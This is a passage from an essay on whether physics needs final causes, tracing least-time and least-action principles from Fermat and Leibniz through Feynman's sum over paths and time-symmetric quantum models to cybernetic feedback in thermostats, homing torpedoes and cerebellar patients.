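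The Jesuit André Tacquet proposed in effect that nature takes the shortest route whenever there is one, so a mirror without a shortest route is no exception. This doesn't work either, because in a complete circle light takes the longest reflected route as well as the shortest ones. The shortest routes have length 2 and run along the diameter to one end and straight back.

### Leibniz's most determined path

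Leibniz tried to keep the final cause while giving up the claim that light's path always minimizes some quantity. In the *Tentamen Anagogicum*, an essay of about 1696, he proposed that a ray follows the "most determined" path, meaning one that is unique in a certain respect. In the circular mirror, the route that reflects 30 degrees to the left of the midpoint has the same length as the route that reflects 30 degrees to the right. As the two reflection points approach the midpoint, the routes merge into one. Leibniz could find such a route by setting a derivative to zero, whether it was the shortest or the longest, so he no longer needed Fermat's imaginary flat mirror.

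The change improves the mathematics but makes the purpose harder to recognise. Getting somewhere as quickly as possible is a familiar aim, but it is odd to aim for a route that has no matching counterpart, whether it is the best or the worst available. Leibniz answered by explaining how God chooses. Silvestri reports Leibniz's example of a wise being asked to make a triangle with a given perimeter. Without other instructions, the being would make an equilateral one, because any other choice would need a further reason to favour one side over another.

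Leibniz had already addressed the dispute about speed in *Optics, Catoptrics and Dioptrics from a Single Principle* (1682), which replaced time with difficulty, the length of a path multiplied by the resistance of the material. If air has resistance 1 and water 4/3, the straight route in the earlier example has difficulty 3.300 and the one that crosses at 1.27 m has difficulty 3.267, so Leibniz's principle gives the same route as Fermat's. Leibniz nevertheless agreed with Descartes that light is faster in water. He argued that when a material hinders light from spreading, the light's force is concentrated on fewer parts and affects them more strongly.

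He thought it a great advantage of final causes that they could lead to the right law before anyone knew what light was. His own derivation supports this, since he reached the correct law despite being wrong about light's speed. But because the derivation worked despite that mistake, it is not evidence about what makes light bend.

In reply to objections like Clerselier's, Leibniz denied that the ray works out the easiest way to its destination. He held that the Creator made light so that it would take the easiest path by its nature. On this view, the ray has no purpose of its own. Yudkowsky could accept this as a meaningful use of teleology, because the intention is in an actual mind that existed beforehand, though one would still need a reason to believe in that mind.

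### Two explanations for every event

Leibniz also made a much more general claim, which McDonough (2008) examines in *Leibniz's Two Realms Revisited*. He wrote that there is a realm of power, in which efficient causes can explain everything in the physical world, and a realm of wisdom, in which final causes can explain it all too. For example, in notes from around 1679 he derived the law of reflection in both ways. In one, the mirror's surface gives way like a spring and throws the light back, while the light's motion along the surface continues unchanged. In the other, the light takes the shortest route by way of the mirror.

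Leibniz soon used similar methods to find the shape of a hanging chain and the curve down which a body descends fastest. Later physics has largely supported him on the mathematics. Physicists still use variational principles, which pick out the actual path by comparing it with nearby possible paths between fixed end points, and McDonough notes that these principles give the same solutions as laws that work forward from one moment to the next.

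It is less clear what Leibniz took this to show about purpose. *Teleology and Realism in Leibniz's Philosophy of Science* (2019) distinguishes three positions in his writings: final causes are only a convenient way to discover laws, they explain every event as completely as efficient causes do, or they explain why the laws of mechanics are what they are. The essay gives a reason to doubt that he could consistently hold the second view. He thought a wise creator would not multiply principles without need, and a second complete set of laws for the same events seems unnecessary. McDonough replies that two sets seem absurd mainly if one thinks of laws as additional things in the world that force events to happen.

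The second position concedes a great deal to reductionists. If efficient causes can completely explain every physical event, as Leibniz believed, then one can always restate the physics without mentioning an end, so it contains no irreducible end-directedness. His defender may answer that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, so the one by efficient causes is no more basic. But interventions reveal an asymmetry between them. Turning a narrow beam at A changes where the light lands, whereas moving whatever stands at B does not change the direction in which the light leaves A. This argument does not affect Leibniz's third position, which concerns God's reasons for choosing the laws and not the behaviour of light under them.

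### Least action

Pierre Maupertuis, a French mathematician, revived the idea in 1744. He accepted Isaac Newton's view that light consists of particles that move faster in denser materials, so he thought that least time led to the wrong law. He proposed that nature instead minimises "action", which is mass times speed times distance. For a ray entering water, this means adding up each distance multiplied by the speed, where Fermat had divided by the speed. Minimising the sum gives v₁ sin θ₁ = v₂ sin θ₂, which is Descartes's equation. If light were 4/3 times as fast in water as in air, the crossing point would again be at 1.27 m, the same point that Fermat's principle gives by assuming that light is slower in water.

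The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler reached an equivalent principle independently, and probably earlier. He applied it to a body whose speed changes as forces act on it, by adding up the action over every short stretch of the path, written ∫mv ds. Euler hoped that someone would derive the principle from final causes, and for about a decade he defended Maupertuis, who called action the true expense of nature.

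Veldman (2023) argues in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the idea of nature always using as little action as possible failed when its supporters tried to state it mathematically. For the idea to hold, action would have to be a limited quantity that gets used up, the amount used would have to be the minimum possible, and the law would have to cover all physical processes.

Euler noticed that reversing the sign of the action, or adding a constant to it, leaves the solutions unchanged. In a budget, by contrast, it matters whether one spends something, spends nothing or is paid. Action can also be written as ∫mv² dt, the integral over time of mass times the square of the speed. Leibniz called that product living force and held that nature conserves it. Patrick d'Arcy, a critic of Maupertuis, asked which of these quantities was nature's real expense, and whether nature saves it or keeps it constant.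 Jean le Rond d'Alembert complained that one could combine distance and time in any number of ways and call the result action.

D'Alembert and d'Arcy also used the concave mirror to show that action is not always a minimum. In a single material the speed is constant, so the longest path has the most action. Some historians consider the mirror decisive on its own. Veldman disagrees, arguing that a defender could say that nature chooses a minimum wherever the shape of the mirror allows one. This is essentially Tacquet's proposal, and the complete circle counts against it in the same way. The mirror therefore seems a stronger objection than Veldman allows, though a defender might still make the weaker claim that nature only tends towards minima.

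Maupertuis ran into further trouble because he wanted one law for light, collisions and bodies at rest. A balanced lever does not move, so its action is zero, which does not determine where to put the pivot. In a collision, the unknowns are the speeds afterwards rather than a path. Suppose a lump of clay moving at 2 m/s hits an equal lump at rest, and they stick together. Maupertuis's rule for collisions in effect chooses the common speed v that makes (2 − v)² + v² smallest, which gives the correct answer of 1 m/s. But for light he minimised a different quantity and compared different possibilities. Veldman concludes that Maupertuis had three similar principles rather than a single law.

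Euler tried to prove that the rule for rest and the rule for motion were equivalent. One step of his mathematical proof assumed something about nature's intentions, namely that because nature is as sparing as possible at each instant, it must also be sparing over a whole motion. He ended up minimising a constant minus the action, which is smallest when the action is largest. Euler then wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself". This contradicts his reliance on nature's thrift, and the contradiction is Veldman's best evidence that the three demands could not be met together.

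Veldman also claims that such problems persuaded scientists to give up the idea, which is harder to establish. D'Alembert did raise objections of all three kinds in the *Encyclopédie* in 1754, but Maupertuis never gave up the idea. Euler stopped defending nature's thrift in print after 1753, though he never renounced it, and his silence could have other causes. By then Maupertuis was in an ugly dispute over who had discovered the principle, and Voltaire had mocked him in a widely read satire.

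Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who generalised the principle of least action, wrote in 1788 that he saw nothing metaphysical in it and took it to be "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics". In his version the action must be either a maximum or a minimum, so the principle no longer implies that nature economises. But it still compares paths between two fixed points, including the one where the motion ends.

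## Whether wave and quantum physics remove the end point from least time

Fermat's principle compares whole journeys from A to B, but Clerselier wanted to know what turns the light when it reaches the water. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens offered the French Royal Academy of Science an answer in 1678 and published it in *Treatise on Light* (1690). He treated light as a wave and proposed that every point it reaches becomes the source of a small new wave, or wavelet. A moment later, the front of the main wave is the surface that just touches all the wavelets.

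### Wavefronts at the surface of the water

Suppose a straight wavefront comes down through the air and meets the water at a slant. Its ray, the line at right angles to the front, makes an angle of 52 degrees with the vertical. When the front reaches one point on the surface, it still has 7.9 cm of air to cross before it reaches a second point 10 cm further along. In that time the wavelet from the first point spreads only 5.9 cm into the water, because light travels 3/4 as fast there as in air. The new front runs from the second point to the edge of this wavelet, so it lies closer to the horizontal than the old one, and the ray bends towards the vertical.

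If the points are a distance d apart and the front takes time t to travel from one to the other, then sin θ₁ = v₁t/d and sin θ₂ = v₂t/d. Dividing gives sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = v₁/v₂, which is Fermat's result. Each step uses only the speed of light at that place and the position of the front a moment earlier. The tilt of the arriving front provides the information that Clerselier said the ray would have to remember.

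The construction also explains why the quickest route matters. At any moment, the front marks the furthest points that light from A could have reached by any route. It therefore reaches B in the time the quickest route takes, and it would get there at the same moment if nothing stood at B.

### Adding up every path

Wavelets spread in all directions, so one might expect light to reach B by every possible route, and in a sense it does. The American physicist Richard Feynman found a way to do quantum mechanics by adding up contributions from all the paths between two points, as *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* (Glick, 2023) explains. We can picture each contribution as an arrow. The arrows have roughly equal lengths, but for light of a single colour, each extra wavelength of path turns the arrow through a full circle. Placing the arrows head to tail gives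 a total arrow, and the square of its length gives the probability that the light reaches B.

Suppose light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres travels 1 metre through air to B. A path that runs straight to a point at a distance h to the side of the midpoint, and then straight to B, is longer than the direct route by about 2h², with all lengths in metres.

| Distance from the midpoint | Extra length | Extra wavelengths | Further shift that reverses the arrow |
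|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0 nm | 0 | 0.354 mm |
| 1 mm | 2,000 nm | 4 | 0.061 mm |
| 5 mm | 50,000 nm | 100 | 0.0125 mm |

Near the direct route, the arrows point in nearly the same direction, so they add up. At 5 mm from that route, moving the path by an eightieth of a millimetre reverses its arrow, so each path cancels against a close neighbour. The paths that matter lie in a band whose width is roughly the square root of the wavelength times the distance, here about 0.7 mm. According to MIT's *Fermat's principle of least time*, an obstacle outside this band makes a negligible difference to the brightness at the destination. This is why the strip of black tape on the water stopped nearly all the light from A to B.

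Feynman asked whether light has to "smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other". The nearby paths do make a physical difference. A slit 0.05 mm wide at the midpoint blocks most of the paths that would have cancelled the light heading elsewhere, so the light spreads over about a centimetre by the time it reaches B.

Blocking some paths can make B brighter. A zone plate is a sheet with opaque rings that stop the light whose arrows would point against the rest. A plate with ten clear zones and ten opaque ones makes B about 400 times as bright as it is with no sheet, and most of that light comes by paths that are not stationary in Fermat's sense. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that light aims to save time. Ordinary waves behave the same way, so the explanation does not depend on quantum theory.

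For a moving object, the angle of the arrow is S/ħ, where S is the modern form of the action (kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time of the journey) and ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A 100-gram ball moving freely at 10 m/s for one second has an action of 5 joule-seconds, so S/ħ is about 5 × 10³⁴ radians. Even tiny departures from the stationary path turn the arrow round many times, so the contributions from these paths cancel.

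The sum over paths still has B as its end point, since we have to specify which arrival point we are asking about. But we can do the same sum for every point on a screen, and nothing in the method singles out any of them in advance.

### Exchanging the end point for a direction

It is possible to get a local rule from Fermat's principle without adding up arrows. Let n be the refractive index, the factor by which a material slows light, and suppose that it depends on the height y, as it does in the air above a hot road. Light following a path y(x) takes the time

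T = (1/c) ∫ n(y) √(1 + y′²) dx,

where c is the speed of light in empty space and y′ is the slope of the path. Now add a small wiggle αη(x), where η can have any smooth shape but is zero at both ends. For a stationary path, dT/dα is zero when α is zero. Integrating by parts, and using the fact that the wiggle vanishes at the ends, gives

∫ η(x) [(dn/dy) √(1 + y′²) − d/dx(n y′/√(1 + y′²))] dx = 0.

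This has to be true for every wiggle, including one that affects only a tiny stretch of the path, so the expression in square brackets must be zero everywhere. If φ is the angle of the ray above the horizontal and s is distance along it, the result simplifies to

dφ/ds = (cos φ/n)(dn/dy).

The ray bends towards the side where the refractive index n is larger, at a rate that depends only on its direction and on the material at that spot. The air above a hot road is denser higher up, so light coming down from the sky curves upwards into a driver's eyes and looks like a pool of water.

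To draw a ray with this equation, we need a starting point and a starting direction but no end point. Butterfield (2004), in *Between Laws and Models*, uses the same kind of derivation to argue against reading final causes into mechanics. The starting conditions and the local equations determine the path, so he thinks an interpretation by efficient causes is "surely just as good" as one by final causes. If the two are only equally good, the question stays open, because a defender of final causes can make the same claim. But sometimes we can work out less from a ray's start and end points than from its starting point and direction. In the circular mirror, one direct route and four routes with a single reflection connect A and B, and we need the ray's starting direction to know which of these it follows.

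In *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature*, Gondran and Gondran (2012) draw a related distinction between two quantities that textbooks tend to confuse. The "Euler-Lagrange action" refers to the end point, and an observer uses it to work out a particle's trajectory afterwards. The "Hamilton-Jacobi action" develops from initial conditions that vary smoothly over space, much as Huygens's wavefront does. They conclude that nature seems to use the second, which involves no final causes. "Use" can only be a metaphor here, but the second version shows that an explanation in terms of action need not refer to an end point.

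### Putting a glass slab in the way

A laser test shows how light differs from a homing device. A laser at A is aimed at a small detector B, 1 metre away, and clamped so that its direction stays fixed. A glass slab 10 mm thick, with a refractive index of 1.5, is then placed in the beam at 45 degrees to it. The light leaves the slab parallel to its original line but 3.3 mm to one side. It misses B, and nothing corrects the miss. A homing torpedo pushed sideways would turn back towards its target.

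Light can still reach B through the slab if it leaves A at an angle about 0.2 degrees different. A lamp sends light in that direction anyway, so B stays lit, and the light can easily seem to have adjusted its route.

McDonough defends Leibniz using Ernest Nagel's requirement that a goal-directed process be persistent, meaning that changes in the system compensate for disturbances. He argues that a ray meets this requirement because its path will generally still be the most determined one between A and B after the material or the mirror changes. With a lamp, some ray fits that description before and after the change, but it is not the same ray. With the clamped laser, no light reaches B.

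A defender could reply that the goal is to follow a most determined path, wherever it leads. The displaced beam does this, since its path is stationary between A and the spot where it lands. But then the slab never interfered with the goal, so the ray had nothing to compensate for.

McDonough also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of a lake that never rises high enough to drown the lilies around it or falls low enough to expose its shellfish. When the lake rises, its surface grows and more water evaporates. McDonough argues that protecting the wildlife is not the lake's goal, because the lake would behave the same way if the wildlife died. Behaviour with a goal has to respond to that goal. The laser beam doesn't meet this sensible requirement if its goal is to reach B, because taking B away doesn't change the beam's path up to where B was.

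McDonough thinks Leibniz's examples are at least minimally responsive and cites a hanging chain. If someone replaces some of its links with heavier ones, the chain takes a new shape that again brings its center of gravity as low as possible. The chain is a better example than the ray because its supports hold both ends in place.

### Whether least action still explains anything

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem thinks quantum theory has removed the appearance of purpose. In *Causation in Science* (2018), she treats least action as one of several constraints on how things can change. Farr (2021), in a review of the book, quotes her remark that Fermat's principle "appears tantalisingly teleological", because a path with special end points seems to presuppose a goal. She answers that the sum over paths explains the principle, and in a passage that Glick quotes, she writes that this "completely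 defeats the teleological interpretation".

Glick takes her argument to be that least action follows from the sum over paths, which involves no purposes, so least action involves none either. He first objects that the derivation is exact only if ħ shrinks to zero, and ħ is not zero. This objection doesn't seem serious for light. Light's wavelength isn't zero either, and wave theory correctly predicts how far the ray picture will fail, for instance behind a narrow slit.

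Glick's next objection is that agreement between two theories does not show which one explains the other. Any successful quantum theory has to agree with least action wherever least action works. One might answer that the sum over paths is more general, since it also covers the cases where least action fails. Glick replies that least action is more general in another way, because it applies to many possible laws of motion, while the quantum theory has only one.

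Glick also doubts that the sum over paths describes causes. Its paths run through configuration space, an abstract space in which a single point represents the positions of all the particles in a system. He argues that talk of paths interfering there must be metaphorical, and that Feynman seems to have treated the paths as a means of making predictions. This is a good objection to the claim that quantum theory provides a mechanism for all of mechanics. It is weaker against the explanation of least time, because light waves interfere in ordinary space.

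Following the philosopher Marc Lange, Glick suggests that least action is a constraint, a principle that limits which laws of motion are possible. Conservation of energy is another example. We would expect energy to be conserved even if the forces were different, and least action seems similarly robust, since it carried over from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. On this view the principle explains why objects move as they do without being a cause, and Glick does not conclude that nature has goals.

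Glick offers two reasons for thinking that it is not a purpose either. First, the action only has to be stationary, so the path need not be the best in any sense. Second, when we apply the principle, we assume the end point and ask about the path, so we do not explain why the object went there. If there were a goal, it would be a feature of the whole journey rather than something at its end. Glick allows that Fermat's principle selects the best route, but this concedes too much, since light in the circular mirror can take the longest reflected route.

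His case for calling least action a constraint is weaker. McDonough quotes the physicists Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, who point out that most sets of simple differential equations can take the form of a variational principle. Least action may therefore fit so many laws more because of mathematics than because of nature. Glick acknowledges that Lange himself says people have more often regarded the principle as a coincidence.

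Part of the disagreement is about the word "causal". Farr explains that Ben-Menahem applies it to any general constraint on change, whereas Lange uses it more narrowly. If Glick is right, efficient causes do not explain everything in physics, but a reductionist about goals does not have to claim that they do. Neither Glick nor Ben-Menahem attributes a goal to light that the reductionist would need to explain.

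### Conditions at both ends

In *The Universe is not a Computer*, the physicist Ken Wharton (2012) argues that physicists calculate by putting in an initial state and computing later ones, and have mistaken this method for the way the universe works. In his alternative, which he calls the Lagrangian schema, physicists specify part of what happens at the beginning and part at the end, then solve for everything in between at once.

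Wharton would object to replacing the end point B with a starting direction. The law of refraction takes the starting angle as an input and gives the final position as an output, while Fermat's principle takes the final position and gives the starting angle. Deriving one from the other therefore does not show that they are the same kind of explanation. He is right about the calculations, but both methods allow exactly the same rays for ordinary light, so his argument has to depend on quantum physics.

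There he describes three challenges to the usual picture. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, no one can know both the exact position and the exact direction of a particle, so the complete starting data are never available. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of how quantum systems change over time, gives only the probabilities of different results, although each measurement has a single result. Wharton considers this the most severe of the three, and his schema avoids it by treating the actual result as one of the conditions at the end. Third, measurements on a pair of entangled particles can agree in ways that their shared past does not explain, at least if that past contains no information about which measurements people will later make. In the Nautilus essay *To Understand Your Past, Look to Your Future*, he and the philosopher Huw Price propose that the later settings of the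 detectors help to explain what the particles were doing earlier.

This would be very close to backward causation, but it would not be a final cause in the sense of a goal of the particles. Random numbers determine the settings in these experiments, and nothing about the particles makes one setting more of a goal than another.

The proposal is still controversial. *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2026) lists such "all-at-once" models among serious attempts to restore symmetry in time, and describes them as compatible with Bell's theorem, which rules out many other explanations of entanglement. *Another Triumph of Locality* (2026) objects that nobody has suggested a mechanism, and that the influence is untestable because it can never carry a usable signal into the past. *The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026) adds that a final condition in classical mechanics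 only describes where the system's own trajectory took it, and warns against treating the selection of quantum experiments by their results as the same kind of condition.

According to *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part I* (2026), the physicist Lee Smolin rejects the underlying picture of laws as timeless constraints from outside, and holds that laws can change as the universe develops. In *Exploring the Lagrangian Schema in Meeting Expectations as an Alternative*, Maghsoudi and Taheri Khorramabadi (2023) think he would probably also reject Wharton's alternative, because it still allows time to be unreal.

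Wharton and Price accept that on everyday scales the future boundary adds no information to what the past already contains. So even if they are right about entangled particles, it would not follow that a supermarket causes a car to move toward it.

### What gives causes a direction

Classical physics by itself creates a difficulty for the reductionist. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the world at one time fixes what happens at every other time, whether earlier or later. Astronomers use the same equations to calculate past eclipses and future ones. Let Z be the driver's turn, E the complete state of the world an hour before it and L the complete state an hour after. Then

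P(Z | E, L) = P(Z | E), and also P(Z | E, L) = P(Z | L).

The earlier and later states each screen off the other from the turn. If screening off were enough to show that the arrival did not cause the turn, it would also show that the driver's belief did not cause it. The reductionist therefore needs another reason to say that causes run from past to future.

The test with the glass slab depends on the same assumption. Light can travel the route between A and B in either direction. If we fix where and in what direction the beam arrives at B and then add the slab, the equations put its starting point 3.3 mm away from A. We hold the start fixed because we can clamp a laser, whereas we can control how light arrives only by arranging something beforehand.

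This suggests that interventions give causation its direction. Changing the driver's belief before the fork changes which way she turns, whereas towing her car to another town after the fork does not. But in a reversible world, a different later state requires a different earlier one, so if the tow truck comes, something in the past must also have been different. We assume this difference was in the truck's history and was unconnected to the driver's turn. Interventions work as tests only because separate things are normally independent before they interact, though often not afterwards.

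That pattern needs an explanation too, and most physicists look for it in the early universe. A stone dropped into a pond sends ripples out to the bank. The laws also allow ripples to start at the bank, close in on the centre and throw the stone out, but the water all round the edge would have to begin moving in precise coordination. We do not see this happen, and the usual explanation is that the universe began with very low entropy. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) observes that, except for the weak interaction, the fundamental equations do not distinguish past from future, so the asymmetry comes from boundary conditions such as this one. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) reports that many recent approaches do not look for the direction of time in the laws.

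In their Nautilus essay, Wharton and Price illustrate the point with a flash photograph of a statue. A single flash explains the complicated pattern of light on the statue, but nobody would use that pattern to explain the flash. Like the flash, the driver's belief is one small fact that helps to explain many others, including the turn, the tyre marks and the car in the car park. A later state that completely determined the turn would have to include the motion of every molecule of air that the car had disturbed.

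*Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) argues that always specifying conditions at the beginning assumes the answer, and that a fair analysis of time's direction should set them at both ends. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* adds the concern that saying entropy "increases" already assumes the direction of time. Neither point seems to refute the reductionist, who needs a real difference between the two directions but does not have to explain why time has a direction. The low-entropy state provides such a difference, and describing it involves no purpose.

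A special condition at the end of time would be more troubling. *Constraints on Reversing the Thermodynamic Arrow of Time from Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2025) considers a universe with both a special initial state and a very low-entropy final state. The final state could make orderly events in between more likely, and a complete explanation of those events would have to mention it. Wharton and Price infer from the consistent direction of ordinary explanations that our future contains no comparable boundary, at least not at a similar distance from us as the initial one. Even if there were one, a condition on the final state of the whole universe would not explain why this driver wanted to reach a supermarket and the driver behind her wanted to get home.

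## Thermostats, homing torpedoes and purpose as negative feedback

The clamped laser beam missed its detector after passing through the glass slab, and nothing brought it back. A thermostat, by contrast, compensates for disturbances. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room returns to roughly the right temperature. This is negative feedback, in which a measured difference from a target triggers an action that reduces it. NECSI, a complex-systems institute, contrasts it with a heating system that measures the temperature outside the house and uses that to calculate how long to run the furnace. Such a system would not compensate for the open window.

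### One cycle of a thermostat

The sensor in an old-fashioned thermostat is a strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as the temperature changes. Turning the dial alters how far the strip has to bend to touch an electrical contact. That distance fixes the set point, the temperature at which the system holds the room. The comparison between the actual and the desired temperature is just a matter of whether the strip touches the contact. An invented morning might go like this:

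| Time | What happens | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The contact moves to the 20 °C position | Someone turns the dial |
| 9:00 | The strip, now at 19.5 °C, touches the contact | Heat has leaked out through the walls |
| 9:00 and 1 second | The boiler's gas valve opens | Current flows through the closed contact |
| 9:05 | The air starts to warm | Burning gas has heated the radiators |
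| 9:20 | The strip, now at 20.5 °C, leaves the contact and the valve closes | Warm air has reached the strip |
| 9:25 | The air peaks at 20.8 °C | The radiators are still hot |
| 10:10 | The strip touches the contact again | Heat has leaked out through the walls |

In a thermostat, each cause begins before its effect. The warmth of the room at 9:20 plays no part in switching on the heating at 9:00. If the gas supply had failed overnight, the strip would still have touched the contact. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating stays off while the rest of the room gets cold, much as a person may drive to a building without knowing it is empty.

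People often describe such a loop as circular causation. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, uses the example of a toilet tank. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float, which closes the valve, so in a sense the valve closes itself. But the opening and closing are different events, and one happens before the other. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the loop as an action A causing an effect B, which causes a new action A′. *The Causa Sui Strikes Back* likewise argues that strictly circular causation is impossible, while accepting that feedback exists.

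Some controllers adjust the heat continuously instead of switching it on and off. The present temperature then determines how strongly the heater works, which affects the temperature a moment later. The later temperature still has no influence on the earlier one.

### A torpedo that steers by sound

A homing torpedo has to follow a moving target. Suppose it has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose, and a ship is ahead of it and to the left. Noise from the ship's propellers is louder at the left microphone. A circuit subtracts one signal from the other, and the difference drives a motor that turns the rudder to the left. As the nose swings round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens. The ship moves on, one microphone again picks up more noise than the other, and the cycle repeats.

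Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. At a range of 750 metres, the torpedo is responding to noise that is half a second old, and a ship moving at 10 metres per second has travelled 5 metres since making it. The crew can exploit the torpedo's reliance on sound by towing a noisemaker far behind the ship. If it is loud enough, the torpedo will steer towards it and miss the ship.

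The torpedo's set point is a difference of zero between two signals. Its circuit doesn't need to represent a ship or an explosion, so the torpedo is a simpler case than the driver, who pictures arriving at the supermarket.

### How gain and delay decide the outcome

Knowing that a torpedo is after a ship does not tell us whether it will get there. That depends partly on how strongly and how promptly it corrects its course. Let e(n) be the error at step n, such as the number of degrees by which the torpedo is off course, and let the gain k be the fraction of the measured error that each correction takes away. Then

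e(n+1) = (1 − k)e(n).

A gain of 0.5 halves the error at every step. With a gain of 1.5, each correction overshoots, so an error of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, then −1.25. The torpedo swings from side to side but still settles on its course. It will settle for any gain between 0 and 2.

Now suppose that each measurement takes one step to reach the rudder. The correction then depends on the previous error:

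e(n+1) = e(n) − k e(n−1).

| Step | Gain 1.5, no delay | Gain 1.5, one-step delay | Gain 0.25, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −20 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −12.5 | 3.13 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 17.5 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 36.25 | 1.09 |

In the third column, the error at step 2 is already −5, but the rudder is still responding to the earlier reading of 10 and pushes the error to −20. To find out when this happens, we try solutions of the form e(n) = zⁿ, which gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is greater than 1/4, both solutions for z are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates. The oscillations die away if k is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. In *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that gave the study of control and communication its name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener derives the same limit of 1 for a slightly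 different loop with a fixed delay.

A steady disturbance causes another kind of failure. If a current pushes the torpedo 1 degree off course at every step, the first equation becomes e(n+1) = (1 − k)e(n) + 1, and the error settles at 1/k. With a gain of 0.5, the torpedo stays 2 degrees off course as long as the current lasts.

The blog post *Aristotle's revenge* (2022) argues that final causes explain feedback systems better than efficient causes do. Its example is a block that a control system keeps balanced. If we know that the system's purpose is to keep the block upright, we can predict, without knowing anything about its motors, that it will respond to a nudge. We had the same advantage in predicting that the rat would swim to its food. But the goal is the same in all three columns of the table, and in one of them the machine gets further and further away from it. We need to know the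 gain and the delay to predict that.

### What the 1943 paper claimed

Wiener had earlier written *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They classified behaviour by comparing what affects an object with what the object does to its surroundings, ignoring its internal structure. Each row below divides the first class of the row above it.

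| First class | Example | Second class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active: the object supplies the energy | A homing torpedo | Passive | A thrown object |
| Purposeful: directed to a goal | A homing torpedo | Purposeless | A roulette wheel |
| Feedback: signals from the goal modify the behaviour under way | A machine following a moving light | Non-feedback | A frog striking at a fly |
| Predictive | A cat heading for where a mouse will be | Non-predictive | An amoeba following a source |

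"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A homing torpedo's goal is to reach the ship. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its maker had a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. An ordinary clock that loses five minutes does nothing to recover them. A clock that reset itself by a radio signal would presumably count as purposeful.

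Rosenblueth and colleagues described the torpedo as "intrinsically purposeful" to contrast it with a gun, which people can aim at a target or fire at random. The phrase could be misread as a claim that the torpedo has a purpose that no designer gave it.

In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Ernst von Glasersfeld objects that the roulette wheel does have a purpose, since a casino would consider non-random numbers a costly failure. He uses the cyberneticist Gordon Pask's distinction between the purpose a designer has for a machine and the purpose an observer finds in describing what it does. This seems a fair criticism of the wording, but the classification still holds, because the ball isn't heading for any particular number even though the wheel has a purpose for the casino.

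The paper is less clear about whether purpose requires feedback. It classes some purposeful behaviour as free of feedback, yet it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because some signal from the goal is needed at some time. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for its eyes to correct once it has started. The frog has to see the fly beforehand, but a single sighting is not a feedback loop, in which the results of an action alter what happens next.

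The paper ends by defining teleological behaviour as "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". Rosenblueth and colleagues said that final causes were beyond the scope of their essay, and they called purposefulness, as they defined it, "quite independent of causality, initial or final". In their view, scientists who rejected backward causation had discarded the useful idea of purpose along with it.

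The paper does not show that present causes can explain purposeful behaviour without future ones, although *The Engineering of Purpose* credits it with doing so. Showing this requires tracing the strip, the valve and the radiators, and the paper's method deliberately leaves out such details. Critics soon questioned whether negative feedback is the right definition of purpose.

### A tremor that engineers predicted

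Some evidence supported the comparison between machines and people. Wiener recounts that he and Bigelow knew overcorrection could make a ship's steering engine oscillate wildly. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made a patient trying to pick up a pencil overshoot it and start swinging uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, and that doctors associated it with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

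Wiener contrasts this patient with one whose spinal cord no longer carries sensations from the legs. That man has to watch his feet as he walks, and he falls over if blindfolded. He lacks the feedback, whereas the cerebellar patient receives it but responds badly. The goal of the movement explains neither failure, since both patients are trying to do ordinary things.

Later experiments support the comparison but suggest that the fault is delayed feedback, whereas Wiener thought that the cerebellum probably adjusts the strength of the response. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, asked 11 patients and 11 healthy people to follow an unpredictably moving target by bending an elbow. The patients corrected their errors with about the same gain as the healthy people but lagged further behind. In the models that fitted best, information about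 the patients' own movements arrived 141 to 183 milliseconds late. The models had no such delay for the healthy people, presumably because their brains predicted the arm's position before sensory feedback arrived.

Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, found a smaller difference in a virtual-reality task with 17 patients and 18 healthy people. The feedback delay was 144 milliseconds for the patients and 123 for the healthy people, and the patients' gain was lower, at 1.0 against 1.3. When the researchers simulated the patients with the healthy gain, tracking became slightly worse, which fits the arithmetic above, where a delayed loop needs gentler corrections. The delays differed most in the part of the movement that people plan from the target alone, without waiting to see their error, at 245 milliseconds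 for the patients and 185 for the healthy people.

In another experiment, Zimmet and colleagues shifted the displayed position of each patient's hand by an amount that depended on the hand's acceleration. When the shift was tuned to each patient, the patients overshot or undershot less. The target was in the same place as before, so the change in their reaching came from the altered signal.

### Steering by a predicted position

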